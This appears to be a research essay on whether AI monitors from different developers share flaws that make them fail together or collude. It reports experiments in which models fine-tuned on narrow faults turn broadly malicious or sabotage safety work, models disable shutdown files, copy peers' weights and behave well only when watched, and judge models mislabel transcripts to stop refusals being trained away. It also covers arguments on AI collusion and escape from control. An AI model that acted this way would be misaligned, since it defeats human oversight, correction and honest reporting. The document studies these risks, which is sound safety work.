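Problems were counted as ones most models failed if at most four of the 14 solved them, and as ones most models solved if at least ten did. Science questions and questions about common misconceptions followed the overall pattern, while commonsense questions showed almost no difference between the two groups. Usama and Chang suggest that models that can't solve a problem fall back on similar, uninformative representations. They suggest that mathematics differs because few methods work there, so models that succeed have to use similar ones.

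These scores may be too high because they come from one of the measures that Gröger and colleagues found to be inflated. Networks with random weights scored 0.864 with each other, while trained networks scored 0.612 in the same control test, so a high score need not reflect anything the models learned. Similarity was also higher on the failed problems in a version of the neighbour test, but only slightly (0.645 against 0.584).

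Pairs of models also had more similar representations when they gave different answers (0.951) than when they gave the same answer (0.906). So even if the Platonic hypothesis is right about representations, it is a poor guide to which models will make the same mistakes.

### From one bad habit to a bad character

Bad behaviour can spread within a model in a way that wrong answers usually don't. Betley and colleagues reported in 2025 that training a model to misbehave in one narrow way can make it misbehave broadly, an effect known as emergent misalignment. Owain Evans, who worked on the experiments and directs the research group TruthfulAI, told Qureshi (2026) that the researchers had further trained a well-behaved GPT model on code with security holes. The model then deceived people and gave malicious advice on unrelated subjects, and in one example praised the Nazis.

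Other developers have found the same effect. When OpenAI repeated the experiment, its model sometimes wrote in its reasoning that it needed to adopt a "bad boy persona". Anthropic trained a model in a more realistic setting, where it learned to cheat on coding tasks. When researchers later had it help with safety research in a real codebase, it tried to sabotage the work.

Evans's leading explanation fits Amodei's account of personas: the new training changes the model's idea of who the assistant is. Pretraining text describes many people who are bad in general, but hardly anyone who is kind and honest except when writing Python. One can express the argument with Bayes' rule:

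odds after training = odds before training × (how well character A fits the examples / how well character B fits them).

Suppose pretraining has made a generally malicious character a thousand times more probable than one who is malicious only in code. Fine-tuning on insecure code leaves that ratio unchanged, because both characters fit the code equally well. If two developers' pretraining data produce similar odds, the same narrow fault in fine-tuning could turn both of their models into much the same character.

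Another experiment supports the idea that models fill in a character from what they learned in pretraining. Evans's team trained a model on 90 harmless facts about one person's tastes and life, such as a favourite composer. The facts fitted Adolf Hitler, and the model began to call itself Hitler and express his political views, which the team had left out of the training examples. Evans says researchers still can't fully explain this, since networks can also learn narrow habits without generalising from them.

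If this account is right, rival models share a vulnerability, but each developer still has to introduce a fault. Several could do so at once by buying the same flawed training environment. The resulting misbehaviour may also depend on the context in which the model learned it. In one experiment, researchers trained a model on recipes that were poisonous if they contained seafood and normal otherwise. When asked how to make money quickly, the model suggested freelancing, but when asked how to do so in the maritime industry, it suggested stealing cargo from ships. Two models could therefore have the same bad character but different triggers, in which case they would seldom misbehave on the same occasion.

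### Changing what a model reads about AI

Amodei's worry about science fiction is a special case of this account, in which the character comes from stories about machines. Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested it in *Alignment Pretraining*. They trained four models with the same architecture, each with 6.9 billion parameters (adjustable values), on about 550 billion tokens, and varied only the text about AI. One model trained on ordinary web text. For another, the researchers filtered out most discussion of AI, including fictional machines such as HAL 9000. The other two received the ordinary text plus synthetic documents, about 1 per cent of the total, in which AI systems faced a high-stakes choice. The systems behaved badly in one model's documents and well in the other's.

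The researchers then told each model that it was an AI assistant and gave it 4,174 scenarios. In each, the model chose between two options, one of them misaligned, such as secretly making a successor model loyal to its own values. The synthetic documents covered situations like those in 2,671 of the scenarios. The other 1,503 tested whether the documents' effect carried over to situations they didn't cover. The table shows how often each model chose the misaligned option before post-training.

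| Training text | Situations covered by the documents | New situations |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 45% | 40% |
| Most discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Stories of misaligned AI added | 51% | 40% |
| Stories of well-behaved AI added | 9% | 6% |

Changing about 1% of the training text cut misaligned choices by at least 80%, with the architecture and training objective held fixed. This is the clearest evidence so far that data can shape a model's behaviour as well as its knowledge.

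The evidence that stories of rebellious machines do harm is weaker. Adding them to the training data raised the share of misaligned choices only from 45 to 51 per cent in the situations the stories covered, and had no effect in other situations. A model choosing at random would score 50 per cent, so neither figure shows a general preference for misconduct. Filtering the data helped, but the filter removed neutral and favourable discussion of AI as well as hostile stories, so the experiment can't show which mattered.

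Tice and colleagues then gave all four models the same post-training. When also instructed to be helpful, harmless and honest, the model trained on ordinary text chose the misaligned option 34 per cent of the time, while the one trained on text about well-behaved AI did so 9 per cent of the time. But the model trained on extra stories of misaligned AI now did better than the one trained on ordinary text. The researchers suggest that exposure to examples of bad behaviour early in training may make such behaviour easier to correct in post-training.

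When the favourable stories were added only in the last 1 per cent of pretraining, models made misaligned choices 15.2 per cent of the time after post-training, close to the 13.2 per cent when the stories were added throughout. Developers who start from the same web crawl could therefore end up with quite different models if they make different additions near the end. The stories did not protect models against emergent misalignment, possibly because the malicious characters in that case come from writing about people, which the experiment did not change.

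These models are far behind the frontier. The researchers trained each version only once, so they couldn't measure how much the results vary by chance. Choosing between two written options is also much easier than behaving well over a long task with real tools. The post-training did not include the reinforcement learning that leading developers now use, which might weaken or strengthen the effects of pretraining.

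### Why frontier models can't settle the question

Frontier developers rarely change one factor at a time. A new model may have new training text, a new architecture and new post-training, so outsiders can't trace its behaviour to any one of them. In Kim and colleagues' regression, models with the same architecture shared more errors, but such models often share training data too, which the regression did not measure.

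Based on the controlled experiments so far, training a monitor on different data is more likely to make it independent than giving it a different architecture. Changing the data altered representations in small networks and behaviour in language models, while image networks with very different architectures still failed on the same images. The evidence for changing the task comes only from studies of representations. None of these experiments measured how often two language models fail together when only one factor differs between them.

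A direct test would train two architectures on two bodies of text, in all four combinations, with the same post-training for each. Three runs of each combination would show how much models differ by chance. Each run by Tice and colleagues took about 20,000 hours on an H100, a powerful Nvidia chip, so 12 runs of that size would take roughly 240,000 hours. Researchers could then give all 12 models the same questions and the same opportunities to misbehave. If models that shared only their text failed together more often than models that shared only their architecture, the text would be the stronger cause, at least at that size.

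## Do shared flaws give AI systems shared goals?

Two AI systems can have the same flaw and still work against each other. Suppose faulty training makes each of two rival companies' models try to keep itself in use by any means. If a customer plans to keep only one of them, each model gains by exposing the other's misconduct. If training had instead made both models oppose the shutdown of any AI system, each would have a reason to protect the other.

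### Rivals, allies and bargainers

A shared flaw can help AI systems check each other if it gives them rival goals. An auditing model whose only goal is a high score will search hard for another model's cheating if it earns points for finding it, though it may also report cheating that didn't happen. But the rivalry can end when both models face the same threat. If exposing one would lead people to inspect both, each does better by not reporting the other.

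AI systems that share a goal can help each other without having agreed to do so. If two models both object to government surveillance, one could sabotage a surveillance program and the other could leave the sabotage out of its audit, even if they had never exchanged a message.

Systems with different goals may still find a bargain that suits them all. Suppose n systems could escape human control together with probability q, and would then divide the world's resources equally. If each values resources in proportion to its share, joining the plot is worth q/n to it. If reporting the plot would stop it and earn a reward worth r, a system gains by joining only if

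q/n > r.

With q at 0.4, joining is worth 0.2 to each of two systems but only 0.02 to each of twenty. A reward of 0.1 would therefore break up a plot among twenty systems but not one between two. This assumes that people would believe the report and keep their promise, and that twice the resources are always worth twice as much to a system. A system that could achieve all its goals with a twentieth of the resources would value joining at 0.4, so the reward would not be enough to make it report the plot.

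Systems can also fail together without coordinating. Two monitors that never learned to recognise a certain kind of back door will both miss it, even if each would report the other for misbehaving.

| Case | Would one system report the other? | Would cutting communication help? |
|---|---|---|
| Same flaw, rival goals | Usually, if it gains from the other's removal | Rarely needed |
| Same flaw, common goal | Often not | Little, since each can act alone |
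| Different goals, profitable bargain | Not while the bargain pays | Yes, unless each can predict what the others will do |
| Joint failure, no coordination | Yes, but it doesn't notice the problem | No |

### Models that protect other models

In *Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models*, a paper for the 2026 ICML machine-learning conference, Potter and colleagues tested whether models would protect another AI agent without being told to. They used eight models: two from Google (Gemini 3 Pro and Flash), two from Anthropic (Claude Opus 4.5 and Haiku 4.5), and one each from OpenAI (GPT-5.2), DeepSeek (V3.1), Moonshot AI (Kimi K2.5) and Z.ai (GLM 4.7). Each worked at a fictional AI company, where it had to grade another agent's work or manage a server that held that agent's weights. If the model did its job properly, the company would shut the other agent down. The model knew the other agent only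 from records of their past work together, which described the relationship as good, mixed or bad.

All eight models sometimes protected the peer. They inflated its scores, edited the file that controlled the shutdown, copied its weights to another server, or followed the rules only when they thought people were watching. Google's models had the highest rates. *AI models will secretly scheme to protect other AI models from being shut down* (Kahn, 2026) reports that Gemini 3 Flash disabled the shutdown mechanism for a peer with a good record in 99.7 per cent of trials, and that Gemini 3 Pro copied a peer's weights in up to 97 per cent. Claude Haiku 4.5 instead refused the task openly, called the shutdown unethical and sometimes tried to talk the user out of it. An open refusal also obstructs a shutdown, but people know about it and can give the job to someone else.

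The researchers varied the peer's record to see whether the relationship mattered. Models protected even uncooperative peers, but protected cooperative ones more. In earlier experiments, models had schemed to save themselves, but Kahn reports that Google DeepMind found this scheming almost disappeared when the prompts stopped stressing how important the model's goal was. Potter and colleagues tried to rule out the same explanation for their results. Dawn Song, who led the peer-preservation research, says that its prompts contained no such language. Her team also ran some scenarios in software that companies use to build agents, and Gemini 3.1 Pro still frequently copied the peer's weights.

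A peer's presence can also make a model protect itself more. In *From Self-Preservation to Peer-Preservation*, Yang found that GPT-4o resisted its own shutdown 1 per cent of the time when the scenario mentioned no peer and 43 per cent when it mentioned one. For Gemini 3 Flash, the rate rose from 2 to 83 per cent. The tendency is not universal, however, as one of the patterns of behaviour Yang identified among the four models tested was full compliance.

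Other researchers repeated part of the original work in *Peer Preservation in LLMs*, using five of the eight models. In most scenarios, models again protected peers more when the relationship had been good. Rates for GPT-5.2 and Claude Haiku 4.5 came within 10 percentage points of the originals, but those for Gemini 3 Flash differed by more than 20. The original team also got different results when it reran Gemini 3 Flash with the same setup, possibly because Google had altered the service. The most extreme figures are therefore a poor guide to that model's current behavior.

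### Solidarity or reluctance to do harm?

The original researchers don't know why the models do this. They suggest role-play, imitation of patterns in the training data, safety training that has made models too reluctant to cause harm, or a real motive to preserve other models. *The AI kill switch just got harder to find* (Rogelberg, 2026) quotes a passage in which they mention both a general aversion to harming other agents and "something resembling AI solidarity".

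*Peer Preservation in LLMs* offers a way to tell these last two apart. One version of the task replaced the AI peer with a human employee who would lose their job after a low score, and kept the relationship history the same. Across four models, protection of the human and of the AI did not differ significantly. A model acting out of loyalty to other AI systems should have favoured the AI peer, so this result fits a general aversion to harm better. It doesn't prove that models treat human and AI peers equally, because small experiments can miss modest differences.

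The difference between the two explanations matters when models are meant to check each other. A model that is reluctant to harm anyone might still report a peer that was about to hurt people, whereas a model loyal to other AIs might not. The scenarios tested don't settle which would happen, because in most of them the peer had only done poor work. One version included supposedly harmful outputs, but the researchers substituted harmless material associated with the colour red.

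Role-play is harder to rule out. In 99 per cent of Kimi K2.5's misaligned runs, its written reasoning showed that it recognised a conflict with its instructions and gave a reason for acting anyway. That makes a misunderstanding unlikely, but a model playing a loyal colleague would write much the same thing. The evidence is also limited because an AI model classified the runs, and because written reasoning may not reveal what caused an action.

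Post-training may change the form of the behaviour more than its frequency. The same researchers tested a 7-billion-parameter OLMo model at three stages of post-training. The combined rate for all four kinds of misconduct changed little across the stages (16.3, 17.5 and 15.1 per cent). The rate of copying weights fell from 9.1 to 2.8 per cent, while the rate of behaving well only under observation rose from 0.7 to 5.0 per cent. If this happens in larger models too, a developer who tested only for weight copying would overestimate how much the training had helped.

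### Would a model protect a rival company's model?

Neither the abstract of *Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models* nor Kahn's account identifies the peer's developer. The results therefore show that models from several companies will protect another agent, but not that one company's model would protect a rival's. A direct test would keep the peer's record the same and change only the name of the peer's developer.

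The nearest evidence suggests that models favour others from their own family. *Welfare Regard in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) examined how models treat agents they work with and models that serve as subjects in experiments, and found that their regard for one another was concentrated within model families. The researchers say they have not established how far this would help models collude. They also cite earlier work in which GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet rated models from their own families higher than expert ratings justified, and in which Claude models favoured Anthropic, often without saying so in their reasoning.

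*LLMs Trust Their Own* (2026) found a similar pattern when models answered a question after seeing a majority choose the wrong answer. They were more likely to follow the majority if it was labeled as their own family, and less likely if it was labeled as another. Only the resistance to other families was statistically significant. The researchers attribute the lack of a significant own-family effect to one small Llama model, which followed unlabeled majorities unusually often and labeled ones less often, whatever the label. Excluding a model after seeing its results gives only weak support for an own-family effect. Even without that effect, distrust of other families would make collusion between different companies' models harder.

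This favouritism may change with what the agents observe. Chen (2026), in *Why LLM Agents Favor Their Group*, assigned agents to groups with arbitrary labels, had them play ten rounds of a game about sharing points, and then tested how they treated strangers from each group. The experiments covered 15 OpenAI models and three Claude models. In some runs, Chen wrote the history of the game in advance. Favouritism almost disappeared when the agents saw everyone share equally, and it reversed when they saw their own group favour the other one. Chen concludes that the agents were copying what they had seen their group do.

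If that also holds for model families, a monitor's bias toward particular agents would depend partly on what it has observed. A Claude monitor that saw GPT agents and Claude agents cover for each other might start doing the same, even if neither Anthropic nor OpenAI had trained its models to. In Chen's experiments, stronger models relied on an individual's record over the group's when the two conflicted, so reliable records of past misconduct might reduce that bias.

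### Judges that protect a refusal

Lynch and colleagues found that a judge model may also give a false report because it agrees with what another model did. They collected 18 transcripts in which Claude Sonnet 4.6 refused an operator's instruction on ethical grounds. The operator wanted help with experiments designed to distress AI models in ten of them, and with surveillance of citizens in the other eight. They then asked a judge model whether Claude had followed the operator's instructions, and the correct answer was always no.

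The experimenters told each judge that its own developer would use transcripts labelled non-compliant as examples of what future models should not do. An honest label would therefore help train the refusal away. Each judge made 90 calls under each condition. The table shows how often the Claude judges gave the wrong label.

| Judge | Honest label would train the refusal away | No stated consequence |
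|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | 85.6% | 27.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 83.3% | 25.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 82.2% | 38.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 74.4% | 18.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 62.2% | 22.2% |

With the same warning, Kimi K2.6 gave the wrong label in 14.4 per cent of calls, DeepSeek V4 in 12.2 per cent, GPT-5.5 in 11.1 per cent and Gemini 3.1 Pro in 1.1 per cent.

The experimenters then reversed the consequence, so that a false label would train the refusal away. Wrong labels fell to 16.7 per cent for Mythos Preview and 3.3 per cent for Opus 4.8. The transcripts and correct answers had not changed, so the judges must have been responding to what the label would do. Some judges also wrote this in their reasoning. One version of Sonnet 4.6's reasoning described the request as an attack on the training process.

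Part of the problem was a loophole in the question, which let some judges argue that a model that refuses an unethical order is complying with its developer's wishes. When the researchers defined any refusal as non-compliance, the Claude judges' rate of wrong labels fell to between 6.7 and 23.3 per cent. But several of them then often declined to give a label, and Mythos Preview failed to give a valid one in 75.6 per cent of calls. Missing labels are inconvenient, but unlike false ones, they alert people to a problem.

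Giving judges an explicit option to decline did not remove the dishonesty either. Under the original, looser definition, Claude judges mostly took the option, but Sonnet 4.6 still gave a false label in 26.7 per cent of calls and Opus 4.8 in 16.7 per cent. Reversing the consequence cut the Claude judges' rates of false labels to 3.3 per cent or less. Other companies' judges showed no such drop, which suggests that their wrong labels had a different cause, such as ordinary mistakes.

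The same thing happened when the judge had conducted the whole audit itself. Opus 4.6 mislabelled all ten of its audits, Sonnet 4.6 mislabelled seven of ten, and GPT-5.4 mislabelled none. When the researchers reversed the consequence, the models mislabelled none of the 30 audits.

### Does this support checking across developers?

On these transcripts, a judge from another company would have been far more reliable than another Claude. The judge and the refusing model apparently had the same objection, probably because one company had trained both, and that was enough to make the judge cover for the refusal without any agreement between them.

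But Lynch and colleagues chose transcripts involving values that Claude models often defend, and did not search equally for values that GPT, Gemini or Kimi might defend. Gemini might mislabel just as often if an honest label threatened a value it was more inclined to defend. The low rates for other companies' models show only that they were more honest about these refusals.

Each judge also believed that it was labelling data for its own developer. In a real check across companies, GPT-5.5 might grade Claude for Anthropic, and its label would affect a rival's future models instead of its own developer's. In some of its reasoning, Opus 4.8 objected to changes in "future versions of me", a motive that would disappear if the label affected only another company's model. It also objected to discouraging any AI from refusing harmful requests, which would still apply. Telling the same judges that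 the data belonged to a competitor would show how much each motive matters.

In the sabotage results described earlier, Gemini 3.1 Pro was the main covert saboteur, and it was protecting another model. In the labelling experiment, the Claude judges were the ones that gave false labels to protect refusals, including refusals to distress AI models. If a company used Claude to check Gemini, Claude might therefore mislabel Gemini's sabotage to protect it, even though the two models come from different developers. Nobody has tested that pairing, and Claude judges may treat secret sabotage more severely than an open refusal. A Gemini judge might report Claude's refusal accurately, so how well a pair works could depend on which model checks the other.

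### Can diversity prevent collusion?

All of these systems are less capable than the ones people most hope to restrain. In *Reframing Superintelligence*, K. Eric Drexler (2019), an engineer then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, considers systems far more capable than people. He argues that people can readily avoid collusion among such systems when using them to answer questions, and that they could then use untrustworthy systems to help solve safety problems, including how to control other AI systems.

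Drexler argues that collusion is easier among a few similar systems that can communicate freely, interact repeatedly and observe what the others do. He proposes the opposite conditions. Several different systems would suggest answers, and others with different training and opposing roles would look for faults in those answers. Designers would restrict which systems could exchange information, and would run fixed copies that keep no memory from one problem to the next. He adds that designers already have practical reasons to build systems this way, because varied critics catch more errors.

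Much depends on whether one honest critic can stop a plot. Suppose one can, and each of twenty critics would join with probability 0.9. All twenty will join about 12 per cent of the time if they choose independently, but 90 per cent of the time if they all reason alike. When a plot needs only a few members, adding critics can raise the risk. If each joins independently with probability 0.1, all three critics in a group of three will join 0.1 per cent of the time, but at least three in a group of twenty will join about 32 per cent of the time.

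Drexler's critics doubt that designers can create these conditions. Language models learn from much of the same public text, so they share a lot of knowledge, and companies connect them to the internet, where communication is hard to restrict. Copies of one model may also cooperate because each can expect the others to make the same choice. Drexler accepts that designers should sometimes treat many copies as a single source of information. He replies that the other objections show only that some arrangements would fail. He claims that some would work, so a critic who says collusion is inevitable has to show that all would fail. *AI Safety Without Trusting AI* restates the case and asks what would make collusion a losing strategy even for a completely self-interested system.

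Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of advanced AI, objects that sufficiently capable systems would cooperate if they all stood to gain. Each could work out how the others were likely to reason, and cooperate if it expected enough of them to cooperate too. They might not even need to exchange messages. People would be left out because they could not predict the systems' reasoning well enough to take part.

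On this view, the systems don't need similar goals to gain from working together, as long as their goals are not exact opposites. Suppose each of two systems values its own control of the world at 1 and any other outcome at 0. If they defeat human control together and toss a coin to decide which of them takes over, each expects 0.5, better than the 0 it gets if people shut both down. Now suppose their goals are exact opposites, so that each values its own victory at 1, the other's at −1 and a shutdown of both at 0. The coin toss is then worth 0 to each, the same as the shutdown, so neither gains from a deal.

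Yudkowsky doubts that developers could make two systems' goals exactly opposed with current training methods. If he is right, removing shared flaws would not be enough to keep the systems checking each other, because systems with unrelated flaws could still reach a bargain.

Others reply that people could be part of a bargain too. A system whose goals differed from its rivals' would have reason to fear them once humans had lost control, since the strongest could take everything. It might do better by siding with people, especially if its goals were partly compatible with theirs. This reply is strongest while people still control enough computers, money and physical security to be useful allies. Yudkowsky's scenario assumes systems so far ahead of people that people would no longer be useful allies.

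He accepts that developers might keep weaker systems from cooperating, but asks what people could do with those systems before someone built stronger ones. Drexler answers that the weaker systems could help design and test defences, so that defenders would be well prepared by the time more dangerous systems arrived. They disagree partly about timing. Both could be right about the systems they have in mind, if collusion is avoidable at first and becomes harder to prevent as systems become more capable.

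The experiments on loyalty and labelling don't test whether models can predict each other well enough to cooperate without communicating. The Hugging Face attack is relevant to one of Drexler's conditions, because OpenAI's agents got around the isolation the company had intended. It shows that designers can't assume an intended restriction on communication will hold. But the agents all came from one company, so the attack is weak evidence about cooperation between rivals.

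## What do failures of uniform crops, software and trading strategies show?

Critics who describe AI as a monoculture take the comparison from agriculture, where uniform crops have failed on a large scale. Computing and finance have had similar failures. In each case, people had good reasons to choose the same crop, software or trading strategy, and the damage came from a weakness in it that few had noticed.

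### The corn blight of 1970

Most American corn grows from hybrid seed, which seed companies produce by crossing two inbred lines. To stop the seed-bearing line from fertilising itself, workers used to remove its tassels, the flowers that shed pollen, by hand. From the early 1960s, companies avoided this labour cost by using Texas male-sterile cytoplasm. A plant inherits its cytoplasm, the part of a cell outside the nucleus, from its seed parent, and the Texas type prevents the plant from producing working pollen.

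Bauer estimates in *The Corn Blight Problem* that 85 to 90 per cent of the corn grown in 1970 had this cytoplasm. Hybrids with different nuclear genes could still share it, so a farmer who planted several varieties had less protection than their number suggested.

Southern corn leaf blight, a fungal disease, had seldom done much harm in the United States, but a new strain, race T, was especially damaging to plants with Texas cytoplasm. Bruns (2017) reports in *Southern Corn Leaf Blight* that scientists discovered race T in the Philippines in 1961 and that it first appeared in the Corn Belt, the main corn-growing region, in 1969. Between February and June 1970 it spread through the south-eastern states. Moist winds then carried its spores north, reaching Minnesota and Ontario by late August.

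The harvest fell about 700 million bushels, or roughly 15 per cent, short of the 4.8 billion forecast, though drought caused some of the shortfall. Jerald Pataky of the University of Illinois puts the losses at more than $1 billion, the most that any plant disease had ever caused in an American row crop.

There had been a warning in 1967, when a Wisconsin seed producer noticed odd symptoms on his corn, caused by a different disease, yellow leaf blight. Two plant scientists, Gayle Worf and Deane Arny, then planted inbred lines that were identical except for their cytoplasm, and only the plants with Texas cytoplasm were susceptible. The University of Wisconsin–Madison's *Texas male-sterile cytoplasm Corn* (2025) reports that when Worf advised seed producers in 1968 to go back to normal cytoplasm on vulnerable sites, the chief distributor of inbred seed asked him, "Young man, do you know what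 you are saying?"

In *Reconsidering the Lessons Learned from the 1970 Southern Corn Leaf Blight Epidemic*, Balint-Kurti and Pataky (2024) argue that the epidemic was an unlucky result of a useful advance, not a grievous error by the industry. Worf's results only partly support this view. The experiment involved another fungus, so it could not have predicted race T, but it showed that the cytoplasm alone could make a plant vulnerable.

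The epidemic lasted one year, which Bauer credits mostly to the weather. Farmers planted somewhat more resistant seed in 1971 than anyone had expected, but a cool, dry midsummer did more to hold the fungus back. Yields set a record even though about 55 per cent of the Corn Belt's acreage had slight or mild infection. An epidemic needs a susceptible crop, a virulent fungus and weather that favours the fungus, all at the same time, so the good harvests of 1971 and the 1960s were weak evidence that the crop was safe.

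### A faulty security update in 2024

Security researchers compared computers to uniform crops long before the largest such failure. In *CyberInsecurity* (2003), Dan Geer and six co-authors warned that because most computers ran Microsoft's Windows, one attack could reach most of them at once. The Blaster worm had spread through a flaw in Windows a month earlier. Microsoft's defenders had a reason to distrust the report, because a trade association whose members included Microsoft's competitors published it, but the technical argument did not depend on who paid for it.

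An update to CrowdStrike's Falcon security software caused the failure of 19 July 2024. Falcon watches for intruders from inside the kernel, the core of the operating system, where an error can crash the whole computer. CrowdStrike regularly sends Falcon small files that describe new threats. According to the company's analysis, one of these files used 21 input fields, but the software supplied only 20 values. When Falcon looked for the twenty-first, it read memory it should not have, and Windows crashed. Earlier files had accepted any value in that field, so Falcon had never needed to look it up. The program that checked new files also assumed there would be 21 values, so it missed the error.

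CrowdStrike withdrew the file after 78 minutes. Microsoft estimated that it had crashed 8.5 million computers by then. Delta Air Lines told investors that it had cancelled about 7,000 flights over five days, losing $380 million in revenue and paying $170 million in extra expenses.

Those 8.5 million machines were less than 1 per cent of all Windows computers. Their failure did so much damage because many of them belonged to airlines, hospitals and banks, which had bought the same security product. Geer and his co-authors were right about simultaneous failure, but measuring the danger by Windows' market share would have missed the component that failed. Macs and Linux computers running Falcon kept working.

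Customers wanted every machine to have the same threat files within minutes, since a delay would give attackers time to exploit the gap, but this speed also spread the mistake. Each computer could be repaired the same way, by restarting it in a recovery mode and deleting one file. But a crashed computer could not download the repair, so staff often had to go from machine to machine. CrowdStrike reported ten days later that about 99 per cent of its Windows installations were running again. It now releases such files in stages, accepting a short delay for some customers so that an error shows up on a few machines first.

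### The quantitative funds of August 2007

Quantitative equity funds use statistical models to pick shares. Many buy shares that look cheap and bet against an equal value of shares that look expensive, so that a general rise or fall in the market should not affect them much. In the second week of August 2007, many of these funds lost heavily, although the American stock market rose on the first two days of their worst run of losses.

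Amir Khandani and Andrew Lo investigated in *What Happened to the Quants in August 2007?* Funds keep their holdings secret, so they simulated a simple strategy of the same general kind. Each day it bought the shares that had done worse than average the day before and bet against those that had done better. The position in share i was

wᵢ = −(rᵢ − average r) / N,

where rᵢ is the share's return on the previous day and N is the number of shares. The strategy lost 1.16 per cent on 7 August, 2.83 per cent on the 8th and 2.86 per cent on the 9th. On the 10th it gained 5.92 per cent.

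Khandani and Lo argue that one large fund had to sell its holdings quickly, perhaps to cover losses on mortgage investments elsewhere. Its trades pushed down the shares it had owned and pushed up the ones it had bet against. Other funds with similar positions lost money too, so some cut their positions to limit their risk, which moved prices further. Nobody had to conspire or even know which other funds were involved. The evidence is indirect, but the quick rebound fits a temporary rush of sales better than it fits bad news about the companies.

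The funds had become alike because they studied the same price histories and published research, and each picked what had worked. As more money followed these strategies, they became less profitable. The simulated strategy earned an average of 1.38 per cent a day before trading costs in 1995, but only 0.13 per cent in 2007. Funds borrowed more to keep their returns up. A fund that had borrowed enough to multiply its returns by four would have lost about 27 per cent in those three days. If it had sold on the 9th, it would also have missed the rebound.

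### When a better algorithm leaves everyone worse off

An outside event exposed the weakness in all three cases. Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, prove that uniformity can do harm without such an event. In their model, two firms each want to hire one person from the same list of candidates. A firm chosen at random hires the candidate it ranks highest, and the other then hires its favourite of the rest. Each firm can rank the candidates with its own staff, whose mistakes are independent of those made by the other firm's staff, or use an algorithm that is slightly more accurate but gives both firms the same ranking.

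Suppose three candidates are worth 2, 1 and 0 to a firm. In the Mallows model, a standard ranking model that Kleinberg and Raghavan use, each pair in the wrong order divides a ranking's probability by a fixed factor. Let that factor be 2 for the staff and 2.15 for the algorithm. The staff then put the best candidate first 57.1 per cent of the time, and the algorithm 59.5 per cent. The table gives the average value of the person a firm hires.

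| | Rival uses its staff | Rival uses the algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| Firm uses its staff | 1.241 | 1.230 |
| Firm uses the algorithm | 1.272 | 1.233 |

A firm gains by using the algorithm whatever its rival does. Two rational firms will therefore both adopt it and get 1.233 each, when they could have had 1.241 each by both keeping their staff. The best candidate then goes unhired 12.9 per cent of the time, up from 11.6 per cent. When the algorithm wrongly ranks that person last, neither firm checks the ranking.

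According to the theorem, for any level of staff accuracy, some more accurate algorithm has this effect if two conditions hold. First, when two independent rankings disagree about who is best, each ranking's first choice must still be better on average than its second. Second, the firm that hires second must do better when the first firm uses a less accurate ranking. Both conditions always hold in the Mallows model. In another standard model, Plackett–Luce, sharing a ranking makes no difference.

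The harm is usually small. It is under 1 per cent in the example above and about 4 per cent in one that Kleinberg and Raghavan give, and an algorithm that was much better than the staff would leave both firms better off. For AI, the incentive matters more than the size of the harm. If the same model is the most accurate monitor available to every company, each can sensibly choose it, yet together they may catch less than they would with a more varied set.

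Kim and colleagues tested a related worry, that applicants rejected by one algorithm will be rejected everywhere. They had 20 language models rate 60 real résumés against 30 job descriptions, then simulated markets in which each firm interviewed its top quarter of applicants. When each of 20 firms used a randomly chosen model, about 20 per cent of applicants got no interview, compared with 0.3 per cent if the firms had picked applicants at random. The 20 firms therefore gave applicants roughly as many separate chances as six firms picking at random.

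That comparison overstates the problem, because some applicants were poor matches and competent firms should agree about them. It also lets firms interview the same people without running short of candidates. In a second simulation, 30 firms filled one job each from 60 applicants, so the number of people hired could hardly change. Successful applicants did best when all the firms used one model, because those who got offers got several and could choose. The firms did worst with a single randomly chosen model and best with the latest model from each of five companies. Those five models made more similar errors than a random selection did, but their accuracy more than made up for it.

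Some joint failures would happen even if each company trained its own model. In *Monoculture Robust Learning*, Cohen, Kleinberg and Reingold (2026) consider a small group of qualified people who may be missing from a training sample. If the group makes up one in a thousand of the population, a random sample of 1,000 people will include none of them about 37 per cent of the time. Every model trained on that sample may then reject members of the group, and retraining with different random settings won't help much. A sample of 5,000 would cut the chance of missing the group to 0.7 per cent.

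### The case for uniformity

Manish Raghavan has since defended monoculture against some of its critics. In *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, Hedden and Raghavan (2026) warn against condemning it based on a quick comparison with crops. They point out that discrimination may be easier to find and correct when one algorithm makes every decision than when many interacting algorithms produce it.

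Hedden and Raghavan also argue that a single system can contain variety. In one set of simulations, firms ranked 1,000 candidates using noisy estimates of their quality. Firms that each relied on their own estimate hired better people than firms that shared one estimate, but firms that all used the average of everyone's estimates did best. But pooling works only if there are independent estimates, and Hedden and Raghavan doubt that companies would always find it practical to collect them.

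The objection they find most persuasive is that a shared system may never collect the evidence needed to correct its mistakes. If it stops recommending a candidate after a few unlucky results, the error may go unnoticed, whereas separate systems would have tried different people. AI monitors could have the same problem. If they all learned where to look from the same record of past misconduct, nobody would discover misconduct elsewhere.

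Economists have also tried to work out how bad the damage can get. Hedden and Raghavan cite a proof that when firms are free to seek their own information, selfish choices can at most halve the total benefit, and usually reduce it by much less. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) likewise concludes that monoculture does not seem to pose a grave risk to overall welfare in the hiring markets it models. These results are more reassuring about hiring than about AI systems escaping human control. A firm that overlooks good candidates bears some of the loss and so has a reason to look harder, whereas most of the harm from an AI escaping control would fall on people who had no say in which monitors to use.

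A single system can still be safer if testers have examined it closely. For example, one monitor might miss 1 threat in 100, while five cheaper ones each miss 1 in 5. If the five fail independently, they will all miss the same threat only about 3 times in 10,000. But if just a twentieth of each one's failures come from a common cause, they will all miss it slightly more than once in 100, and the single monitor is better.

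Variety also makes testing and repair more work, because a warning that restrains one model may not restrain another. If everyone used the same model, researchers could concentrate on it, and its developer could correct every copy at once. But the developer would then expose every customer to any mistake in the correction, as CrowdStrike did.

### How far do these cases apply to AI?

People remember these three cases because they went badly. Many uniform systems have run for decades without a disaster, so we can't use these cases to estimate how often uniformity leads to one.

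These failures apply most directly to AI monitors that fail by accident. If several companies' monitors shared a gap that made them skip a certain kind of file, an attacker could exploit it whatever the monitors' motives, much as the race T fungus exploited corn with Texas cytoplasm.

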